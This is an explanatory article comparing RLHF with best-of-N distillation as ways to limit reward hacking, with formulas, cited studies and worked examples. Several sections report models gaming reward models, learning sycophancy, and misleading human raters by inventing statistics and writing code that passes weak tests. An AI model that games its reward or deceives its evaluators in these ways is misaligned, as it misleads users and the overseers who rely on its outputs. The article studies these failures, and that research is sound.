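# Reward hacking in RLHF, and whether distilling best-of-N avoids it

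## What RLHF optimises, and what distilling best-of-N changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains by reinforcement learning to give answers that the second network scores highly. Developers use RLHF because people can often recognise a helpful reply or a faithful summary without being able to write a rule for one.

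The second network, the reward model, makes errors. Training the language model hard for a high score often leads it to exploit those errors with answers that score well but serve the reader badly. This is called reward hacking. One proposed alternative to reinforcement learning is to sample several answers, keep the one with the highest score, and train the model to imitate it. This method still relies on the reward model to select answers, though a model that only imitates answers it could already give seems to have little room to go wrong.

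### The RLHF pipeline

Developers start with a pretrained language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They fine-tune it on good answers that people have written, still by next-token prediction. This supervised fine-tuning produces the reference model. In later steps, developers sample candidate answers from the reference model and measure how far further training moves the model away from it.

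Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the whole procedure to one task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained their reference model on posts that included the poster's own summary. They then gathered summaries from several sources, showed hired labellers two at a time beside the post, and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset of the tasks, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful readers disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs.

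The reward model turns these choices into a score. It starts as a copy of the supervised model with one new output, a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To fit it, researchers assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

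Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the other one. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance; a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the labellers' actual choices in the dataset $D$ come out as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

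This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave it unchanged, so a score means little unless it is compared with the scores of other answers to that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

With the reward model frozen, training turns to the language model, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi$. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

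$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model seldom gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the policy gives twenty times as often as the reference model loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points of reward.

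Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the same penalty, applied at each token, as a way to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), still presents the Bradley–Terry reward model and the KL-penalised objective as standard RLHF.

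*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its score. In theory, RLHF too only reweights what the reference model could already write, so the contrast between "searching" and "imitating" is less sharp than it sounds.

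Nobody can compute that ideal policy directly, because it would mean scoring every possible text. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work either, because gradients cannot pass through the step in which a model samples its words, as Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *SuperHF*. Researchers therefore approximate the ideal policy with policy-gradient algorithms. The best known in RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In outline, PPO samples an answer, scores it, compares the score with a separate value network's prediction, and raises or lowers the probability of the answer's tokens accordingly. It then samples again from the changed model.

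RLHF can produce good results. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%.

### When the score and the answer part company

The true reward of an answer is how good it is by the standard the designers intended. Nobody observes it directly, so training uses a proxy reward, here the reward model's score. Three terms describe the problems this substitution can cause.

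Suppose, for illustration, that labellers are comparing summaries of Reddit posts like those in Stiennon and colleagues' paper. They are in a hurry, favour summaries with concrete detail, and seldom check each detail against the post. A reward model trained on their choices will score detailed summaries higher, even when the details are false. This difference between the proxy reward and the true reward is called reward misspecification. It is present in the reward model before any policy is trained on it.

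Early in training, the policy adds the cycling and the nerves from the post, and the summaries improve by both the proxy and the true reward. But a 48-token summary has room for only a limited number of useful facts, and an invented fact earns just as much proxy reward. Some summaries start to include a picnic that the post never mentions. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the misspecification, at the expense of the true reward. The average summary may still improve for a while, because real improvements elsewhere outweigh the invented details. Overoptimisation begins when those improvements no longer outweigh the inventions, so further training raises the average proxy reward while making the average summary worse.

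The same rise and fall is common in practice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always improves that model's score, while quality as judged by humans improves only at first and then often declines. Since asking people at every step is expensive, many experiments replace them with a second, usually much larger reward model, called the gold reward model. It stands in for the true reward and labels the comparisons used to train the proxy. Researchers can then plot the proxy and gold scores as training proceeds.

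The literature uses these terms more loosely. Wang and colleagues note that "reward overoptimization", "specification gaming" and several other names are used for the same or closely related problems. Their own definition of misspecification is narrower in one respect, because it requires the proxy to rank some answers in the wrong order. A reward model that ranked every summary correctly but exaggerated the gaps between their scores would not be misspecified under their definition. The distinction matters in practice here because exaggerated gaps change the policy that RLHF aims for, but not which of several answers scores highest.

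### Best-of-N, and training on the winners

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. For each prompt, it draws N answers from the reference model, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. The method is simple and effective, but every reply takes N generations instead of one.

Best-of-N distillation moves that cost into training. The aim is a model whose single answer has the same distribution as the best-of-N winner. In the plainest version, developers run best-of-N over a large set of prompts, discard the losers, and fine-tune the model on the winners with the loss

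$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\text{best-of-}N}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Distilling best-of-N is ordinary next-token training on machine-selected answers instead of human-written ones, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the procedure rejection sampling and lists WebGPT, Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the projects that used it.

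Expert iteration repeatedly samples answers from a model, fine-tunes it on the high-scoring ones, and samples again from the improved model. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) draws K answers to each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes on the best answer to each, and repeats until the reward stops rising. SuperHF (Mukobi and colleagues) does the same with small batches and adds a KL penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. The selection compounds with each round. Sessa and colleagues observe that taking the best of N from a model that already behaves like best-of-N amounts to best-of-N² on the original, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal one round of best-of-1,024.

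| Part of the process | RLHF | Best-of-N distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters and their comparisons | Needed | The same |
| Reward model | Bradley–Terry fit to the comparisons | The same |
| Source of the answers it scores | The policy, as it changes | The reference model; in expert iteration, the latest model |
| What the score does | Its size scales the update | Its rank decides which answer survives |
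| Policy update | Policy gradient, usually PPO | Next-token training on the winners |
| Main control on optimisation | β and the length of training | N and the number of rounds |

Distilling best-of-N changes the policy update but keeps the same preference labels and reward model. In the Reddit example, the labellers are just as hurried, and the reward model still scores summaries with the invented picnic too highly. If one of sixteen sampled summaries contains the picnic and scores highest, it goes into the training set as an example to imitate.

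The developers of these methods mostly wanted to replace PPO for other reasons. Dong and colleagues complain that PPO typically keeps four networks in memory at once, whereas RAFT can load one at a time. Mukobi and colleagues found PPO-based training erratic. Across their sweeps of training settings, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged, and the reward rose in only 15% of the RLHF runs, compared with 85.4% of the SuperHF runs. They hypothesised that the reward model is the part of RLHF that matters and that PPO may be dispensable, which is an argument for keeping the reward model despite its flaws.

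In BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind train the model on a weighted sum of two losses. One is the imitation loss above. The other penalises the model for giving answers that best-of-N would seldom return, and its gradient has the same form as a policy gradient in RLHF. They describe BOND as a new RLHF algorithm, so results for BOND may not fully apply to pure imitation.

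### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The claim that distilling best-of-N avoids reward hacking can mean that hacking disappears because the model only imitates, or, more weakly, that some hacking remains but less than RLHF produces at the same proxy reward.

The weak form needs its last five words because a method that optimises less will usually hack less, and a comparison between best-of-4 and a long PPO run would show only that. Erik Jenner suggested in a comment on Buck's forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) that perhaps filtering seems safer only because nobody filters hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does.

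Nobody appears to have claimed in print that distilling best-of-N eliminates reward hacking. A search found no outright statement of this, and the nearest candidates concern other methods. *AI alignment solution highly performing reward free agents*, a forum post written with AI assistance, discusses eliminating reward hacking by training a model to predict which action people will consider best in hindsight, but concedes that the approach might still fail. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking can be prevented on the Reddit summarisation data by retraining the reward model to be pessimistic and then optimising the policy against it without any KL penalty. That is close to the opposite of replacing the policy update.

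In a comment on Buck's post, davidad argued that reinforcement learning breaks the link between looking good to raters and being good, and that equally powerful filtering does not. He expected a second kind of error, from ordinary noise in the measure, to remain under either method, and he was not optimistic about filtering as a way of aligning AI. Buck replied that without further assumptions about how scores and real quality vary together, there is no particular reason to think reinforcement learning is worse. Both were discussing filtering a model's outputs, whereas distillation also trains a model on the filtered outputs.

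The weak form has more support, though much of it is tentative. Dong and colleagues say that RAFT "helps to mitigate" reward hacking because developers can monitor the selected samples, which works only if someone reads them and recognises the problem. They also hypothesise that ranking makes the method more robust to noise in the reward. Mukobi and colleagues report that SuperHF achieves a favourable trade-off between high reward and low reward hacking, but they credit its KL penalty with much of the benefit and warn that training on filtered samples alone can easily bring back the collapse onto a few outputs seen in reinforcement learning. *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, another forum post, makes a similar case for a related technique in which a model learns to write text that matches a given human rating. It argues that the model exploits raters more as the requested rating becomes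 more extreme, so asking for a high but not extreme rating should reduce the exploitation.

Sessa and colleagues give the most precise account. They show that best-of-N solves a KL-penalised problem of the RLHF kind, with $\beta$ equal to $1/(N-1)$ and the logarithm of the answer's quantile in place of the raw score, apart from a small correction for ties. The quantile is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises this new reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7, so the objective mainly favours avoiding bad answers. Because the new reward depends only on rank, an answer that the reward model overrates by a thousand points gets no more weight than one that narrowly comes first.

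Sessa and colleagues "conjecture" that these two properties make the rank-based reward more robust to hacking than standard RLHF. This is plausible when the reward model gets the size of a score wrong. The rank-based reward offers less protection when the model gets the order wrong, because a response with an invented picnic still ranks first if the model scores it highest. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* treats best-of-N itself as open to hacking, so it adds a penalty to the selection step for moving away from the reference model. Sessa and colleagues also warn that a larger N improves performance at first, but too large an N will eventually cause overoptimisation.

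## Known failures of RLHF, from the raters to the trained model

RLHF can fail at every stage. Raters misjudge answers, the reward model generalises wrongly from their judgements, and policy training exploits both kinds of error and adds problems of its own. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) catalogues these failures by stage. It calls a problem tractable if better RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. Distilling best-of-N does not obviously count as such a method, because the paper defines RLHF broadly, as a combination of feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation, and best-of-N distillation has all three.

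The April 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues extends the catalogue to AI judges and automatic checkers. These can replace human raters but leave the same kind of gap between the score and what the designers wanted. The survey also groups exploits by target. The simplest inflate surface features such as length, others fake the reasoning behind an answer or take advantage of the evaluator's blind spots, and the most serious tamper with the tests, logs or tools people use to check the work.

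### What raters miss

Raters work quickly, often on subjects they do not know well. Casper and colleagues point out that payment per example encourages cutting corners, and that some workers now pass such tasks to a chatbot. More time helps only partly. In one experiment they cite, people with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Sometimes raters also lack the information they need. In another experiment, people judged a robot hand from two-dimensional images and could not tell whether it was reaching for an object or just moving into their line of sight to it, so the hand learned to block their view instead of reaching.

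Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on a reward with these weaknesses (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, it wrote a Python program. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then trained it further with PPO.

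The reading task used two reward models. One learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the students in a pilot study, who typically checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

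The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten computing and electronics students to judge answers from before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes for each answer and students had ten. They were not told which model had written each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
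|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reading models became better at defending wrong answers by inventing more convincing statistics, quoting selectively from the passage and contradicting themselves less. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes the students looked for first.

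Three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length, so a reader with more time might have rejected more of these arguments. But the same limit applied to answers from before RLHF, so the limit alone cannot explain the rise. Better training judgements did not prevent the problem either, since the reward model built on untimed judgements produced the largest increase in accepted errors.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they used reinforcement learning to train against actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the model misled raters far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the reward, more than PPO, caused the misleading answers. They did not train a model on best-of-N winners, so their results cannot show whether imitation would have misled people less. It would probably still have misled them to some degree, because the reading model already made up evidence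 before RLHF. A selector with the same weaknesses as the raters would discard the irrelevant or nonsensical inventions and keep the convincing ones.

### The pull towards agreement

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, although they could name the real poet when asked. When the user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest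 drop for Llama 2.

To see whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the raters' choices from these features and got 71.3% of held-out pairs right. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

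Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They applied best-of-N, with N up to 32, to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. This made the answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. They then tracked the reinforcement learning run that produced Claude 2 and found that biased feedback and repeated misattributions became more common during training.

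One form of sycophancy fell under best-of-N and rose under reinforcement learning with the same reward model. This is encouraging for imitating best-of-N answers, but the evidence is weak because the two tests started from different models, the reinforcement learning run used its own mix of training prompts, and choosing among 32 answers is mild optimisation compared with a full training run.

Best-of-N did not cancel the reward model's bias either. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scored it, best-of-N consistently selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. In a harder test, they prompted a model to flatter, drew 4,096 answers for each of 266 common misconceptions, and kept the highest-scoring answer. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal selector that always picks a truthful answer if there is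 one still returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because none of the sampled answers was truthful. With Claude 2's reward model, the figure was about 75%. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but best-of-N did not select it. Distilling the selected answers would have trained the new model to repeat those misconceptions.

Later studies disagree about how much sycophancy comes from raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that earlier work overcounted sycophancy by including agreement with users who were right. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer supported the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The grader's verdicts matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

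In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Raters often preferred agreement where it was deserved, with a gap of 14.5 points for valid factual claims in hh-rlhf. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 3.4 points in hh-rlhf but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Some groups of raters therefore reward flattery, but only in some situations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even if the raters are right to prefer agreement, a dataset full of deserved agreement could wrongly teach a reward model to reward agreement in general.

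*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through training in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the copies with only supervised fine-tuning scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained copies. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

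All three families used direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a closely related method, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so the result is weak evidence about PPO against a reward model. A sizeable part of the fine-tuning data also came from frontier models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from the raters used to train those models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this influence.

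*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to separate two behaviours in 13 model checkpoints. Even base models shifted towards an answer when the prompt contained someone's claim that it was right. But when a user objected after the model had answered, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. This tendency to give in to objections was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2. The study measured only the letter each model chose, so the results might differ in longer conversations.

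These findings weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, though not Sharma and colleagues' evidence that some preference data rewards it. They also cast doubt on imitation as a cure, because supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation and produced much of the sycophancy in these models. A model trained to copy agreeable answers becomes agreeable, even without reinforcement learning.

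Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not reliably help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, under scoring rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising them produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement. Because the researchers picked values likely to cause trouble, the result shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

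### When raters disagree

The choice of raters also affects the trained model. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, and that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Across three major RLHF projects, agreement among raters, or between raters and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. Standard training treats disagreement as noise around one correct score, so the majority's preference prevails.

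Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer an answer. Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters always value answer A at 1, while answer B is worth 10 but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time. Raters will choose A in 60% of comparisons, although B's recognised value averages 4.

A Bradley–Terry reward model would score A about 0.4 points above B, which reproduces the 60–40 split. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, best-of-8 returns A 99.6% of the time, and the ideal RLHF policy with β = 0.1 returns it 98% of the time. Both methods almost always return the answer that a modest majority preferred, and best-of-N does so however small the lead. RLHF could preserve more of the split with a larger β. At β = 1, it would return A 60% of the time.

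### Errors that the reward model adds

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when the raters' judgements are perfect. It is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and many different rules fit them. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental problem, because several rules may fit even unlimited data.

A reward model's accuracy is only limited evidence that it rewards good responses. According to Sharma and colleagues, a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on hh-rlhf predicted about 72% of the raters' choices. Some of the other 28% is noise that no model could predict, because people often disagree. But a systematic preference for flattery could also cause some of those errors, and it could even produce correct predictions if the raters share it. Developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results, but Casper and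 colleagues warn that this test also relies on human approval, so it can miss the same errors.

Length is the standard example of a misleading rule. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes models that associate verbosity with factuality. Formatting and politeness can mislead a reward model in the same way. Wang and colleagues call these "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many human standards into one number, and they are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning. Wen and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023) for a case where a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes led a language model to write longer but worse answers.

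Sharma and colleagues measured a related effect using their list of misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a short, truthful correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Both corrections were true, so the improvement came from the explanation. The comparison was biased towards the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts. It also tested detail and persuasiveness together, so it does not isolate the effect of length.

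Best-of-N can pass a reward model's length bias on to the distilled model. Suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed among the reference model's answers. The reward model scores quality correctly, in standard deviations, but adds half a point for every standard deviation of extra length. The winners of best-of-16 will be about 0.8 standard deviations longer than the average answer, and the extra length won't benefit the reader. Distillation then teaches the model to write at that length.

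In this case, imitation protects no better than RLHF at the same proxy reward. If the ideal RLHF policy has the same average score as best-of-16, both methods lengthen answers by exactly the same amount. They change how often each score occurs, but not the mixture of quality and length among answers with a given score.

Imitating best-of-N answers is more likely than reinforcement learning to avoid the reward model's errors on answers unlike its training data. Reinforcement learning can steadily push the language model towards text that the reward model scores wrongly. Casper and colleagues report that without a KL penalty, it often leads language models to produce nonsense. Best-of-N draws all its candidates from the reference model, so most of them are within distribution for a reward model trained on similar text. Expert iteration loses some of this advantage each round, because it samples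 from the newly trained model.

### What policy training adds

Errors in the reward model matter because training acts on them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief. Let $A$ be 1 for such an answer and 0 for any other, and let $U$ be the answer's quantile among the reference model's answers, ranked by score. For a single prompt, and ignoring ties, the increases under the ideal RLHF policy and under best-of-N are

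$$\Delta_{\text{RLHF}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},\qquad \Delta_{\text{best-of-}N}=N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

The covariances and the average are both over the reference model's answers. A positive covariance means that sycophantic answers tend to receive more weight than others. The formulas have the same form, so both methods increase sycophancy when sycophantic answers are too common among the high-scoring answers. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that training shifted behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose penalising agreement in the reward, which leaves the training algorithm unchanged.

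Best-of-N picks the top-scoring answer regardless of the margin, so its results can differ widely from RLHF's when a reward model badly overrates a few answers. For example, half of the reference model's answers might correct the user and score 1, while 49% agree with the user and score 0, and the last 1% agree in a way that wrongly earns 10.

| Method | Average proxy reward | Share of answers that agree |
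|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Ideal RLHF at the same proxy reward | 1.3 | 48% |
| Best-of-100 | 6.7 | 63% |
| Ideal RLHF at the same proxy reward | 6.7 | 78% |

With four samples, best-of-N seldom finds one of the overrated answers, so it mostly selects corrections. RLHF at the same average score gets much of its improvement from the overrated answers and leaves sycophancy almost unchanged. With 100 samples, best-of-N usually finds an overrated answer, and sycophancy rises above its starting level. It remains lower than under RLHF, which fits the weak form of the claim but not the strong form. Best-of-N had no advantage in the length example, so its benefit depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

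Imitation can largely avoid the instability of reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning as highly sensitive to its starting conditions and hard to reproduce, which fits the diverging runs that Mukobi and colleagues saw. Best-of-N distillation, by contrast, trains on a fixed set of answers, at least within each round.

The case is weaker for loss of diversity. Casper and colleagues report that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, and that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. They suspect this is partly because training switches from imitating a whole distribution of text to maximising reward. Best-of-N distillation returns to imitation, but the distribution it imitates is already narrower. The 60–40 example shows how narrow it can become when N is only eight.

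Less variety can also be an improvement. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". Saying "probably" every time is better than saying "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth time. Losing variety matters more when the task calls for it, such as when a model should reflect a range of views.

A trained model may also learn something other than what its designers meant to reward. Casper and colleagues explain that this can happen even when every reward is correct, because the intended goal may coincide with another goal throughout training and differ from it only when the model meets new situations. The reward in Wen and colleagues' study was imperfect, but their programming model similarly became better at passing the kind of test that people write without becoming better at programming. It trained on the two easiest tests for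 each problem, yet its incorrect programs could also pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, which it had never seen.

A model trained by imitation can still learn the wrong goal. A winning program might pass because it solves the problem or because it handles a few simple cases, and a model that copies it could learn to do either. Wang and colleagues warn that learning small shortcuts can lead to broader misbehaviour, including deception.

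Repeated training creates problems whether or not developers update the reward model. If they collect new comparisons from the policy as it changes, features that the reward model overrates appear more often in the new data and underrated ones disappear. Raters can't correct the mistake once the underrated features are gone. If developers keep the old reward model instead, the policy moves away from the text that the reward model scores reliably. Casper and colleagues call both problems tractable, for example by collecting fresh labels at suitable intervals. Developers using expert iteration face the same choice between collecting new comparisons and keeping the old reward model.

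### Which failures a different update could change

Because rater and reward-model errors arise before the policy update, imitation can at most exploit them less.

| Failure | Effect of replacing RLHF with best-of-N distillation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters miss errors | Untouched | The same judgements train the reward model |
| Raters favour agreement or confidence | Untouched | The selector inherits the preference |
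| One score hides disagreement | Untouched, or worse at large N | Even a tiny lead decides the winner |
| The reward model ranks answers in the wrong order | Untouched | A bad answer that ranks first still wins |
| The reward model exaggerates the gaps between scores | Reduced | Selection ignores the size of the lead |
| The reward model favours length or formatting | Untouched | Longer or more polished winners become training examples |
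| Unfamiliar answers receive unreliable scores | Reduced | The reference model supplies the candidates, at least in the first round |
| The policy exploits reward-model errors | Possibly reduced | The effect depends on the type of error and on N |
| Training is unstable | Mostly removed | Next-token training on fixed answers replaces PPO |
| Outputs lose diversity | Possibly reduced at small N | Selection itself narrows the range of answers |
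| The model learns a different goal from the intended one | Untouched, as far as anyone has shown | The winning answers can fit several goals |
| Errors build up over repeated training | Reduced in a single round | Further rounds change the candidates again |

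## The mathematics of best-of-N and of copying it

A student model that imitated best-of-N perfectly would give each answer as often as best-of-N does. Those frequencies follow a short formula, so we can derive a perfect student's failures from the formula. We need experiments to find out how closely real students match it.

### The distribution of the winners

Take one prompt and rank every answer the reference model might give by its proxy reward. Let $F(y)$ be the quantile of answer $y$, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Suppose for now that no two sampled answers tie. A single answer from the reference model is then equally likely to land at any quantile, so it lands at or below $u$ with probability $u$. The winner of $N$ independent draws lands at or below $u$ only if all $N$ draws do, which has probability $u^N$. The derivative, $Nu^{N-1}$, is the factor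 by which best-of-N changes the probability of an answer at quantile $u$:

$$\pi_N(y) = N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

With $N=4$, the top answer becomes four times as likely, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as likely. Answers above the 63rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely. With $N=16$, this threshold rises to the 83rd percentile, and the median answer becomes about one two-thousandth as likely as it was originally.

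Best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model produces a certain exploit once in 10,000 answers, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 10,000, however much the reward model overrates it. The ideal RLHF policy has no such limit, because a high enough reward can make even a very rare answer likely. This advantage of best-of-N applies only to rare exploits. If one answer in ten contains the exploit, the limit for best-of-16 is above 100% and so has no effect.

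### How far the winners drift from the reference model

By the formula above, the winners' KL divergence from the reference model is $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F]$, where the average is over the winners. The winner's quantile has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\log F] = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u \; du = -\frac{1}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

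The win rate is the probability that the winner outscores one fresh answer from the reference model. The fresh answer scores highest of the $N+1$ draws with probability $1/(N+1)$, so the win rate is $N/(N+1)$.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Neither formula depends on the reward model. A perfect reward model and one that ranked answers purely by length would give the same KL divergence and the same proxy win rate at each $N$, so neither number measures whether selection improves the answers.

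The KL divergence of best-of-N is also the same on every prompt, while that of RLHF depends on the spread of scores. If all the answers to a prompt score within 0.01 points of one another, the ideal RLHF policy at $\beta=0.1$ changes their relative odds by at most 11%, but best-of-16 still moves 1.84 nats. If the tiny score differences are random noise, this does little harm to the average quality. If they track length or flattery, best-of-N selects for those traits just as strongly as on any other prompt, while RLHF would barely move.

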